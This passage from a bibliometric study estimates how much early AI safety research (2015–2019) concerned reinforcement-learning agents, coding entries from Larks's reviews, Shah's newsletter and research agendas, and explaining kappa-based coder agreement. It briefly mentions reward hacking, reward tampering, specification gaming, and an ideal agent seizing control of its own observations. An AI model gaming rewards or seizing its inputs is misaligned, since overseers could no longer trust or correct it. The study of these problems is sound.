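Each review ends with a list of references, with 67 entries for 2016, 65 for 2017 and 142 for 2018. The sample is every third entry, starting with the third, which gives 22, 21 and 47 entries. This rule lets anyone reproduce the sample and prevents the coder from picking familiar papers. The lists are alphabetical, so each author's papers appear together and a regular interval spreads the sample across authors. For example, five papers on logical uncertainty by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues are entries 47 to 51 in the 2016 list, and the sample includes two of them.

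The reference lists include more than technical safety research, so the count leaves out non-technical work, jokes, surveys and research agendas, and older works that Larks cites as background.

| Year | Sampled entries left out |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 Pathways to superintelligence catastrophe; 9 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*; 33 MIRI's technical agenda; 42 Legal liability; 45 Taxonomy of dangerous AI; 54 Ethics of outer space |
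| 2017 | 3 AI policy white paper; 9 *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*; 18 Reply to François Chollet; 21 *There's No Fire Alarm*; 27 *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning*; 33 Infrastructure workshop; 36 Larks's 2016 review; 39 *Corrigibility*; 48 *G.K. Chesterton on AI Risk*; 51 *Global Catastrophes*; 54 *Reconciliation Between Factions* |
| 2018 | 6 *The Moral Machine Experiment*; 9 AI in life extension; 12 *Superintelligence Skepticism*; 15 Impacts of nuclear war; 21 *The Virtuous Machine*; 24 *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*; 36 *Geoengineering Tensions*; 39 *AI Governance*; 45 Great-power coordination; 60 Discontinuous progress; 72 Future generations in UK policy; 102 *OpenAI Charter*; 111 Incentives of AI developers; 114 Natural extinction risks; 129 Normative uncertainty; 132 Classification of AI catastrophes |

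That leaves 57 technical entries. The verdicts below are based on each entry's title and, where there is one, Larks's description. An empty cell means no, and "disputed" counts as a no. Every other technical entry stays in, even if its title has no visible connection with safety, because dropping such entries would replace Larks's selection with the coder's.

| Year | No. | Work | Described by Larks | Strict | Broad |
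|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6 | *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* | | | |
| 2016 | 12 | *The Off Switch* | Yes | | Yes |
| 2016 | 15 | *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision* | | | |
| 2016 | 18 | *The AGI Containment Problem* | Yes | | |
| 2016 | 21 | *Exploration Potential* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2016 | 24 | *Quantilizers* | | | |
| 2016 | 27 | *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* | Yes | | Disputed |
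| 2016 | 30 | *Safely Interruptible Agents* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2016 | 36 | *A Logic of Proofs for Differential Dynamic Logic* | | | |
| 2016 | 39 | *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* | Yes | | Yes |
| 2016 | 48 | *Inductive Coherence* | Yes | | |
| 2016 | 51 | *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* | | | |
| 2016 | 57 | *Verbalization* (robots that narrate their experience) | | | |
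| 2016 | 60 | *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* | | Disputed | Yes |
| 2016 | 63 | *Beyond Parity Constraints* | | | |
| 2016 | 66 | *Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization* | | | |
| 2017 | 6 | *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* | Yes | | Yes |
| 2017 | 12 | *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* | | | |
| 2017 | 15 | *The Off-Switch Game* | Yes | | Yes |
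| 2017 | 24 | *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* | Yes | | |
| 2017 | 30 | *Mean Actor Critic* | | Yes | Yes |
| 2017 | 42 | *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* | | Yes | Yes |
| 2017 | 45 | *Human-Aligned Artificial Intelligence Is a Multiobjective Problem* | Yes | | Disputed |
| 2017 | 57 | *Should Robots Be Obedient?* | Yes | | Yes |
| 2017 | 60 | *Towards Personalized Human AI Interaction* | | Disputed | Yes |
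| 2017 | 63 | *Heart of DARCness* | Yes | | |
| 2018 | 3 | *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* | Yes | | Disputed |
| 2018 | 18 | *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* | Yes | | |
| 2018 | 27 | Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge | Yes | | |
| 2018 | 30 | *Techniques for Optimizing Worst-Case Performance* | | | |
| 2018 | 33 | *Algorithm for Aligned Artificial General Intelligence* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
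| 2018 | 42 | Uncertainty estimates for image segmentation | | | |
| 2018 | 48 | *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* | Yes | | |
| 2018 | 51 | *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* | Yes | | |
| 2018 | 54 | *Embedded Agency* | Yes | | |
| 2018 | 57 | *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples* | | | |
| 2018 | 63 | *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* | Yes | | |
| 2018 | 66 | *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* | | Disputed | Yes |
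| 2018 | 69 | *AI Safety via Debate* | Yes | | Yes |
| 2018 | 75 | Side effects and relative reachability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2018 | 78 | *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* | | | |
| 2018 | 81 | *AI Safety Gridworlds* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2018 | 84 | Goal inference in human-robot collaboration | | | Yes |
| 2018 | 87 | *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* | Yes | | |
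| 2018 | 90 | Variants of Goodhart's law | Yes | | |
| 2018 | 93 | *EnsembleDAgger* (safe imitation learning) | | | |
| 2018 | 96 | *Active Inverse Reward Design* | Yes | | Yes |
| 2018 | 99 | *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* | | Yes | Yes |
| 2018 | 105 | *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* | | | |
| 2018 | 108 | *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
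| 2018 | 117 | *AI Safety and Reproducibility* | | | |
| 2018 | 120 | Value Learning sequence | Yes | | Yes |
| 2018 | 123 | *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents* | | | |
| 2018 | 126 | *Factored Cognition* | Yes | | |
| 2018 | 135 | *Moral Decision Making Frameworks* | | | Disputed |
| 2018 | 138 | Ethics shaping for reinforcement learning agents | | Yes | Yes |
| 2018 | 141 | *Challenges to Christiano's Capability Amplification Proposal* | Yes | | |

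The totals by year are:

| Year | Entries sampled | Technical entries coded | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 22 | 16 | 2 (13%) | 5 (31%) |
| 2017 | 21 | 10 | 2 (20%) | 6 (60%) |
| 2018 | 47 | 31 | 6 (19%) | 11 (35%) |
| All | 90 | 57 | 10 (18%) | 22 (39%) |

The strict share is far below half in every year. Counting the three disputed entries as RL raises the total to 13 of 57 (23%). Searching the titles for "reinforcement learning" would find only four of the ten entries that pass the strict test, along with two that fail it.

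FLI's grants partly explain the low figure for 2016. Larks read more than 26 papers that these grants had supported and listed many without discussing them. Six of the 16 technical entries come from five academics who won FLI grants in 2015 (Steunebrink, Liang, Platzer, Veloso and Ermon), and none of the six counts as RL under either rule. Without these six entries, the strict share would be 20% and the broad share 50%.

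Both strict entries for 2017, *Mean Actor Critic* and *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, look like general RL research, and Larks doesn't describe either. If we count only the 31 entries that Larks describes across the three years, the strict share is 19%, almost the same as before, and the broad share rises to 45%.

### Starting from a different entry

The 60% broad share for 2017 is based on only ten papers. One way to test it is to draw the other two possible samples from the same list, starting with the first or second entry. The table lists the technical entries in those two samples. S marks a strict verdict, which also counts as broad, and B marks broad only.

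| Start | Technical entries |
|---|---|
| First entry | *Learning from Lions* (B); *Plausibility and Probability in Deductive Reasoning*; *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning*; *Deep Learning from Crowds*; *DropoutDAgger*; *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (S); *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (B); *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*; *Trial without Error* (S); *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2* |
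| Second entry | *Servant of Many Masters* (B); *Microscopy Cell Segmentation*; *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*; *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (S); *Functional Decision Theory*; *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-Based Training*; *Are GANs Created Equal?*; *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors*; *Cheating Death in Damascus*; *AlphaGo Zero and Capability Amplification*; *Value-Decomposition Networks* (S); *The Unintended Consequences of Overfitting*; *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*; *Agent-Based Learning for Driving Policy Learning*; *Agile Off-Road Autonomous Driving* |

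Each of the three samples contains two strict papers, so the strict shares are 20%, 13% and 20%. The broad share varies much more, at 40%, 20% and 60%. Together the samples cover all 35 technical entries in the 2017 list, of which 6 (17%) are strict and 13 (37%) are broad. The apparent peak in 2017 therefore resulted from where the sample happened to start.

Coding the whole list also shows that *Servant of Many Masters* and *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* are two titles for the same work, as Larks notes. They are next to each other in the list, so a sample of every third entry could not contain both.

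### Which organisations studied RL agents in 2018

The sections of the 2018 review allow a more complete count because Larks describes each organisation's work in turn. Ten organisations have at least one technical work there, again excluding agendas and surveys. S and B mean the same as in the last table.

| Organisation | Technical works described | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | *AI Safety Gridworlds* (S); examples of specification gaming (S); relative reachability (S); Atari agents that learn from preferences and demonstrations (S); *Psychlab* (S); data centre cooling | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
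| CHAI | *Shared Autonomy* (S); *Active Inverse Reward Design* (B); *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (B); *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (B); Value Learning sequence (B); *Legible Normativity* (B); *Incomplete Contracting*; *Bottle Caps*; *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| FHI | *Active Reinforcement Learning* (S); "indifference" methods (B); impossibility of deducing preferences (B); *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
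| MIRI | *Embedded Agency*; *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*; *Challenges to Christiano's Proposal* | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| OpenAI | *AI Safety via Debate* (B); *Supervising Strong Learners*; *Universality and Security Amplification* | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Google Brain | Adversarial attacks competition; Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge; *Motivating the Rules of the Game* | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
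| Australian National University | *Algorithm for Aligned AGI* (S); *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (S) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Ought | *Factored Cognition*; *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Foundational Research Institute | *Approval-Directed Agency* (S); *Surrogate Goals* | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | *Ramsey and Joyce* | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
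| Total | | 10 of 35 (29%) | 18 of 35 (51%) |

DeepMind accounts for half of the strict total. Its team built test environments for RL agents, collected cases in which agents earned their reward in unintended ways, and looked for ways to stop agents from causing side effects. Someone who knew the field mainly through DeepMind would reasonably conclude that safety research was about RL agents. Without DeepMind, the strict share falls to 5 of 29, or 17%.

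CHAI produced more of these works than any other organisation, but most of its works are about inferring what people want. It produced five of the eight works that are in the broad count but not the strict one, which is much of the reason the broad share is just above half.

MIRI's new secrecy also affects the total. Larks found that MIRI had published essentially nothing in 2018 apart from a few posts, and said this put a reviewer in a "very awkward" position. If MIRI had released ten more theoretical papers, the strict share would have been 22% instead of 29%, and the broad share 40% instead of 51%.

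These 35 works also provide a check on the sample, which includes 17 of them. The strict count includes four of the 17 (24%) and the broad count includes seven (41%). Both shares are somewhat lower than those for all 35 works, especially the broad one.

A donor might prefer to count only the best work. Larks called seven papers in the 2018 review excellent, five of them technical: the gridworlds, the debate proposal, *Supervising Strong Learners*, and FHI's papers on indifference and on deducing preferences. Only the gridworlds paper clearly passes the strict test, but four of the five pass the broad one. Larks praised the gridworlds but noted that only one of the papers that cited them over the following year had used them.

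### How Shah chose what to summarise

Shah sent the newsletter's first issue to himself and one test reader in April 2018. A year later it had 889 subscribers, several times his estimate of the number of technical and policy researchers in the field. He described himself as keeping a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers and sending out a weekly list of changes to it. The spreadsheet is public and sorts his summaries by category.

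Shah found papers through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and a recommendation service that learned from his earlier choices. A list built this way will lean towards its author's interests, and Shah's research was mainly on deep RL, as he explains in *What's been happening in AI alignment*. After a year he thought the spreadsheet gave fairly good coverage of the subfields he knew best. He often left out good work on agent foundations because he found it hard to understand, and the spreadsheet had nothing from before 2018. Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks had joined as writers by then, and new writers can also change the coverage, since Hendrycks, for example, works on robustness.

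By then there was also too much research to summarise, so Shah expected to cover a smaller fraction of it and add only links for the rest. Anyone counting rows in the spreadsheet should therefore count papers with and without summaries separately, because a link alone shows only that Shah came across a paper, not that he chose to read it.

Shah's overview of the field, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, has similar gaps. It barely covers interpretability, uncertainty estimation, adversarial examples and assured autonomy, because Shah had not been following those fields. It also omits or only briefly links to papers whose main contribution is a better score on some measure. Much of the work in the neglected fields concerns classifiers, so a count based on the overview would probably overstate the RL share.

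The 35 works from Larks's 2018 review give a rough idea of how much such gaps matter. Suppose a reader with Shah's interests had compiled the list and left out Google Brain's three works on adversarial examples, as well as three works on the foundations of agency and decision-making (*Embedded Agency*, *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, and *Ramsey and Joyce*). The strict share would rise from 29% to 34%, and the broad share from 51% to 62%. On the broad count, a clear majority of the work would then appear connected with RL, even though the research itself was the same.

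### What the newsletter's titles show

Shah gave the newsletter's issues descriptive titles starting with number 54, in spring 2019. The 25 titles from there to number 78, which mentions Larks's end-of-year comparison, show what he chose to headline, but they can't be used to count the papers inside the issues.

Twelve of the 25 issue titles don't indicate technical safety research. Issues 55, 59 and 61 are about policy or the history of the arguments, and 69, 72 and 74 are about a book, research priorities and a way of dividing up the problem. The titles of 56, 60, 63, 65, 75 and 77 are about AI or machine learning in general. The other 13 are in the table.

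| Issue | Subject in the title | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | Keeping a boxed AI system unambitious | Disputed | Disputed |
| 57 | Robustness in AI safety | | |
| 58 | Mesa optimization | | |
| 62 | The causes of adversarial examples | | |
| 64 | Deep RL with uncertainty about the reward | Yes | Yes |
| 66 | Two kinds of robustness | | |
| 67 | Environments for studying inner alignment failures | Disputed | Disputed |
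| 68 | A theory of impact based on attainable utility | | Yes |
| 70 | Helping humans who are still learning their own preferences | | Yes |
| 71 | Avoiding reward tampering | Yes | Yes |
| 73 | Finding catastrophic failures in agents | Disputed | Disputed |
| 76 | Dataset size and robustness; a benchmark for safe exploration | Half | Half |
| 78 | Formalising power and instrumental convergence | | Yes |
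| Total | | 2.5 of 13 (19%) | 5.5 of 13 (42%) |

Titles are a weak basis for coding. Issue 73, for instance, is about agents that break, but a coder can't tell from the title how those agents learned. If all three disputed issues count as RL, the strict share more than doubles to 42% and the broad share rises to 65%. A coder could settle most of these cases by reading the summaries.

### Filtering by tag or category

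Filtering either source by label would be quicker than coding each paper, but it can miss relevant papers. For 2019, Larks tagged each paper with one of 19 labels, including "RL", "CIRL" (the human-robot game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues), "ML_safety", "Security" and "Agent Foundations". Larks chose the tags informally and advises readers to search for more than one, since a paper may fit several. Counting only the "RL" tag would miss any paper on RL agents tagged only with another label, such as "ML_safety" or "Security", so the tags can help a coder find papers but can't replace the five questions. The Larks counts above therefore stop at 2018, since a figure for 2019 requires coding that year's papers one by one.

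The newsletter is also harder to count because Shah covered general progress in AI as well as safety. Issue 75 leads with a system that plays Atari games and Go using learned models of the games. This is RL research, but it aimed at better play rather than safety, so it belongs in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Issues 64, 71 and 76 lead with safety work on RL agents, but a coder might classify that work by problem, under learning preferences, reward tampering or safe exploration, instead of under RL.

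Suppose a spreadsheet used "reinforcement learning" as a category for general progress and sorted safety papers by problem. Filtering on that category would return the Atari and Go paper, which isn't a safety paper, and miss the safety papers from the other three issues. The total would be one when it should be three. Before using a category from any such list, a coder should read a dozen of its entries, then search the other categories for papers on RL agents.

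### Comparing the two sources

The strict share is 29% for the works Larks described by organisation in 2018 and 19% for Shah's headlines in 2019. The broad shares are 51% and 42%. Shah's figures are lower, though we might expect the opposite given his interests. We can infer little from this gap about the field or the two reviewers, because the counts cover different years, only one or two papers per issue are headlines, and the classification of the disputed headlines could by itself reverse the order.

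A proper comparison would match individual works from the same year:

1. List every technical safety paper from 2018 in Larks's references, and every one from April to December 2018 in Shah's spreadsheet.
2. Drop the papers from before April 2018 from Larks's list, since the newsletter had not started.
3. Code all the remaining papers with the same rule, without looking at which list they came from.
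4. Work out the RL share separately for papers in both lists, papers only in Larks's and papers only in Shah's.

If Shah's preference for RL explains the difference, RL should make up a larger share of the papers that only he lists than of those that only Larks lists. Larks's extra papers should include more theory and more work on adversarial examples. The comparison would still leave out papers that are in neither list. Larks gave little attention to research from outside the organisations that donors could fund, and the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* has the same tilt. Shah depended on what appeared in his feeds.

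## Counting research agendas

Larks and Shah mostly listed finished work, whereas a research agenda sets out problems for others to work on. For example, MIRI's web page *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* offers its open problems as a guide for researchers who want to start early.

The agenda on that page, by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), is about how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. MIRI announced it that December in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), just before the period begins. It still belongs in the count because MIRI's researchers worked mainly from it until mid-2016. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which first appeared in a magazine in 2015, covers topics from unemployment and the law on self-driving cars to the security of machines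 that outperform people at most mental tasks.

Two agendas followed in the summer of 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes five ways machine learning systems can cause accidents. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky et al., 2016) sets out eight topics for MIRI's second agenda. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2016), a talk on the MIRI agenda that August, lists one of the agenda's assumptions, that future AI might closely resemble present-day machine learning.

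The gridworlds, debate and reward modeling papers also set out problems for later work, as does *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). It proposes iterated amplification, one of the six approaches in Carroll's survey. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what a theory of agents would need if the agent is part of the world it acts on.

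In the table, an agenda passes a count if more than half of its problems pass. "Disputed" counts as a no.

| Agenda | Date | Authors | Intended system | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | December 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein (MIRI) | Ideal agents smarter than humans | No | No |
| Research priorities | 2015 | Russell and colleagues (Berkeley, MIT, FHI) | AI of every kind | No | No |
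| Concrete problems | June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues (Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford, Berkeley) | RL agents and supervised systems | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment for advanced machine learning | July 2016 | Taylor and colleagues (MIRI) | Much more capable versions of present systems | No | Disputed |
| Gridworlds | November 2017 | Leike and colleagues (DeepMind) | RL agents | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | May 2018 | Irving and colleagues (OpenAI) | Systems that answer questions | No | Yes |
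| Iterated amplification | October 2018 | Christiano and colleagues (OpenAI) | Systems that learn tasks too hard for a person to judge | No | No |
| Reward modeling | November 2018 | Leike, Krueger and four others (DeepMind, Mila) | RL agents | Yes | Yes |
| Embedded agency | February 2019 | Demski and Garrabrant (MIRI) | Agents that are part of their environment | No | No |
| Total | | | | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

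The strict share is 33% and the broad share 44%, but these percentages mean little. With only nine documents, each one moves the share by 11 points, and reversing the one disputed verdict would raise the broad share to 56%. The choice of documents matters as much. The debate and amplification papers each propose one method instead of a list of problems, and a coder who excludes them for that reason gets three of seven (43%) on both counts. The documents also overlap. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei each co-wrote three of them, and *Embedded Agency* returns to much of MIRI's 2014 agenda. The table is more useful as a list of cases in which to examine the reasons for each verdict.

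### An agenda that uses RL agents as examples

Amodei and colleagues write that they focus "for concreteness" on RL agents and supervised learning systems, and that similar problems are likely to arise in other kinds of AI. On that basis, a coder could record the research object as machine learning in general, which would change the strict verdict to "no".

The contents of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" support counting it as a reinforcement-learning agenda. It introduces side effects with an RL agent that knocks over a vase because its reward covers only moving a box. Under "scalable oversight", it proposes training an agent that sees its reward only a small fraction of the time and must otherwise learn to rely on signs of success that are easier to observe. It suggests trying this first on a simple balancing task, with the reward shown in a random 10% of runs, and then on Atari games.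 It also suggests toy environments in which careless exploration ends in disaster. Only the last of the five problems, how a system should behave in conditions unlike its training, is mainly about other systems, such as speech recognisers that make confident mistakes on noisy recordings.

The coding procedure classifies projects by what they analyse, so this agenda is included in the strict count. The agenda's claim that its problems are general is relevant to a separate question, whether the field prepared for the wrong systems. If reward hacking works the same way in a language model, research on RL agents may still have been good preparation, but counting what projects analysed can't show whether it was.

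### An agenda about ideal agents

Soares and Fallenstein compare their aim with the early theory of computer chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the full tree of moves. No computer could run it, but the description showed what practical programs were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein want the same kind of description for general intelligence, and none of the work requires training a system.

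The agenda does discuss a reward-maximising agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI. This ideal agent considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. Soares and Fallenstein use it mainly to show what is missing, since it stands outside its environment and an agent that scored well by AIXI's standard would probably seize control of its own observations.

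The usual models of RL leave out four of the agenda's six topics: agents inside their environment, choices that other copies of the agent will also make, uncertainty about the results of a calculation, and trust in a more intelligent successor. The other two, accepting correction and learning what the operators want, would qualify under the broad count, but two of six is too few for the agenda as a whole to qualify.

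Demski and Garrabrant give an example that shows how far this work is from learning by trial and error. An agent that knows its own program can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds one where *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. One such statement is "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the $5. The second half would then be true because, in logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and by Löb's theorem this is enough for a proof to exist. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

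Whether work counts as reinforcement learning can depend on the mathematics a researcher chooses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the same gap between agent and environment using variants of AIXI, which they call a "reinforcement learning agent". The broad count and the keyword count both include their paper, although the broad count excludes an agenda on the same subject.

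### Counting problems instead of documents

Splitting the two agendas of 2016 into their separate problems gives 13 items.

| Agenda | Problem | What the authors mainly analyse | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete problems | Avoiding side effects | An RL agent that knocks over a vase | Yes | Yes |
| Concrete problems | Avoiding reward hacking | Agents that exploit flaws in their reward | Yes | Yes |
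| Concrete problems | Scalable oversight | RL agents that seldom see their reward | Yes | Yes |
| Concrete problems | Safe exploration | RL agents that try dangerous actions | Yes | Yes |
| Concrete problems | Robustness to distributional change | Predictors, such as speech recognisers | No | No |
| Advanced machine learning | Inductive ambiguity identification | A classifier that tells tanks apart | No | No |
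| Advanced machine learning | Robust human imitation | A system that answers as a person would | No | Disputed |
| Advanced machine learning | Informed oversight | An RL system that helps a person assess it | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced machine learning | Generalizable environmental goals | An agent that values the state of the world instead of its sensor readings | Disputed | Yes |
| Advanced machine learning | Conservative concepts | A system that learns from examples what a screwdriver is | No | No |
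| Advanced machine learning | Impact measures | An agent with a penalty for side effects | No | Yes |
| Advanced machine learning | Mild optimization | A system that settles for a good enough result | No | No |
| Advanced machine learning | Averting instrumental incentives | Agents whose goals a person can switch | No | Yes |
| Total | | | 5 of 13 | 8 of 13 |

Counting by document gives a share of 50% on both the strict and broad counts, because *Concrete Problems* qualifies and MIRI's second agenda does not. Counting by problem lowers the strict share to 38% and raises the broad share to 62%. Four of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* (80%) qualify on both counts. In MIRI's second agenda, one of eight (13%) qualifies on the strict count and four of eight (50%) on the broad one.

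Informed oversight is the only strict problem in MIRI's list, and that classification is debatable. Taylor and colleagues ask how to train an RL system to act in ways that a human can judge accurately, but their main example is a program that writes novels and might plagiarise. A coder who relied on this example could answer no to the second coding question, because the program's writing need not change the situation it faces next.

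Some of the 13 problems are nearly the same. In MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the announcement of the second agenda, a chart matches four of its topics, sometimes very roughly, with problems in the other one:

- impact measures with side effects
- environmental goals with reward hacking
- informed with scalable oversight
- ambiguity identification with distributional change

Merging each pair leaves nine problems. The share is four of nine (44%) if a merged problem passes the strict count when either version does, and two of nine (22%) if both versions have to pass. The figures differ because of pairs like impact measures and side effects. These are much the same problem, but they are counted differently because Amodei and colleagues write about an "RL agent", while Taylor and colleagues write more generally about an "AI system".

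Merging scalable oversight and informed oversight also loses information. Taylor and colleagues point out that the first deals with expensive human feedback, and the second with a system that is complex and may be deceptive.

### Weighting agendas by their followers

Equal weighting counts an agenda that nobody took up the same as one that a whole team worked on. Weighting each agenda by the number of people who worked on it would come closer to measuring what the field did, but there is little evidence to base those weights on.

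The clearest evidence is MIRI's plan, announced with its second agenda in July 2016, to split its time about equally between the new agenda and the old one. Dividing its seven research fellows equally gives each agenda 3.5 people. OpenAI and Google Brain, whose staff had co-written *Concrete Problems*, each had about one full-time safety researcher.

One of the four agendas published by then passes the strict count, which gives a share of 25% if all four are weighted equally. If the two researchers at OpenAI and Google Brain followed *Concrete Problems*, the share weighted by people is 2 of 9 (22%). If DeepMind's three or four researchers did too, it is about 5.5 of 12.5 (44%). The gridworlds paper gives some support for including DeepMind's researchers, because Leike and colleagues credit *Concrete Problems* with the problem of side effects. But they trace safe exploration to a 2014 paper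 and distributional shift to a 2009 book. *Concrete Problems* calls safe exploration arguably the most studied of its five problems. Counting everyone who worked on safe exploration as a follower would credit the agenda with research that predates it.

Signatures are an even weaker guide. More than 8,000 people signed the open letter based on the research priorities of Russell and colleagues. Weighting agendas by signatures would give that document nearly all the weight, even though signing a letter doesn't commit anyone to doing research.

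Citations are easy to count, but a paper can cite an agenda without using it, as Larks found with the gridworlds. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites both the debate and the reward modeling papers, so a citation count would count this paper about debate towards reward modeling too. Reading later papers to see how they use an agenda is slower but more reliable. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), for example, takes up one of the five concrete problems and cites several earlier attempts at it.

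A measure of what people worked on from 2015 to 2019 should also leave out those who took up an agenda later. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) redesigns debate so that an honest debater needs far less computation than in the original proposal. Several of the plans in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) build on amplification. Both papers show that agendas outside the strict count had lasting influence, but neither is evidence of what people worked on during the period.

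### Checking for missing agendas

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) provides a check on the table. It lists six agendas and collections of problems, five of which are in the table. The sixth, a 2017 agenda by Stoica and colleagues at Berkeley, covers topics such as security against attackers and explainable decisions, and the reviewers write that its connection to AGI "has all but vanished". A list based on topic would include it, but one based on motive probably would not.

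The review dates from May 2018, so it can't be used to find missing agendas from after that date. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes related agendas in order of year and is a useful second check. *Risks from Learned Optimization* and Eric Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services*, both reports from 2019, also belong on a longer list. According to Everitt and colleagues, Drexler had already argued by 2017 that AI research could become superhuman by automating itself with specialised tools, without any agent that plans towards a goal.

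Adding these two reports and the Berkeley agenda would make 12 documents. Depending on how these three are classified, the strict share would be between three and six of 12 (25% to 50%). The broad share would be between four and eight of 12 (33% to 67%) if the classification of the disputed agenda is also left open.

A list of published agendas would still omit some organisations. Everitt and colleagues had to infer the agendas of CHAI, FHI and the Australian National University from their recent publications. Because the list would leave out CHAI's work on inferring what people want, it would probably understate how much of the field's planned work belonged in the broad count.

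## Measuring coding mistakes and the uncertainty of the share

Reversing disputed verdicts shows how much a share could change, but only accounts for doubts the coder noticed. A coder can also misread an abstract, draw an unlucky sample or work from an incomplete list. A researcher can check for each of these problems, starting with the coding.

### Agreement between two coders

A second person should code the same items using the same written rule, without seeing the first person's decisions. In an invented example, two coders apply the strict rule to 40 projects.

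| | Second coder: RL | Second coder: not RL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: RL | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| First coder: not RL | 2 | 26 | 28 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

They agree on 34 of the 40 projects (85%), but two people who mostly say no would often agree by luck. The first coder says yes to 30% of the projects and the second to 25%. If they gave those answers at random, they would both say yes to 7.5% of projects (30% × 25%) and both say no to 52.5% (70% × 75%), so they would agree on 60%. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining 40% they achieved:

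κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

There is no agreed standard for a good kappa. The medical study *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* uses two scales. A kappa of 0.625 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but "moderate" on McHugh's. Landis and Koch called their own cut-offs completely arbitrary, according to *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*.

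Kappa also falls when one answer is rare, and strict RL projects are rare in several of the surviving records. Suppose the coders have the same six disagreements, but both say yes to only one project and both say no to 33. They agree on 85% of the projects, but kappa drops to 0.17. *Whose Safety?* had this problem when two language models judged whether safety or ethics was a main goal of each paper. The models agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46 because most answers were yes, so the study also reports Gwet's AC1, which was 0.79. AC1 has the same formula as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of yes answers.

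AC1 can mislead in the other direction. In the invented example, it rises from 0.75 to 0.82 when RL projects become rare, even though the coders now agree on only one of the seven projects that either called RL. Printing the four cells of the table is safest, because readers can then calculate any agreement measure themselves.

The coders should record kappa before they discuss their disagreements, because agreement after a discussion doesn't show how clear the rule was. They can then sort the six disagreements by cause. If one coder made a slip, they correct it. If the abstract left out something important, they read the paper. If the rule was ambiguous, they rewrite it and both code all 40 projects again. They add any project they still can't settle to the list of disputed items. If they settled none of the six, the share would lie between 20% (8 of 40) and 35% (14 of 40).

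If the coders discuss only their disagreements, any item on which they both made the same mistake stays uncorrected. For example, the abstract of Irving and colleagues' debate paper could mislead both coders about the paper's experiment. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) recommend that an expert also review a random sample of the items the coders agreed on.

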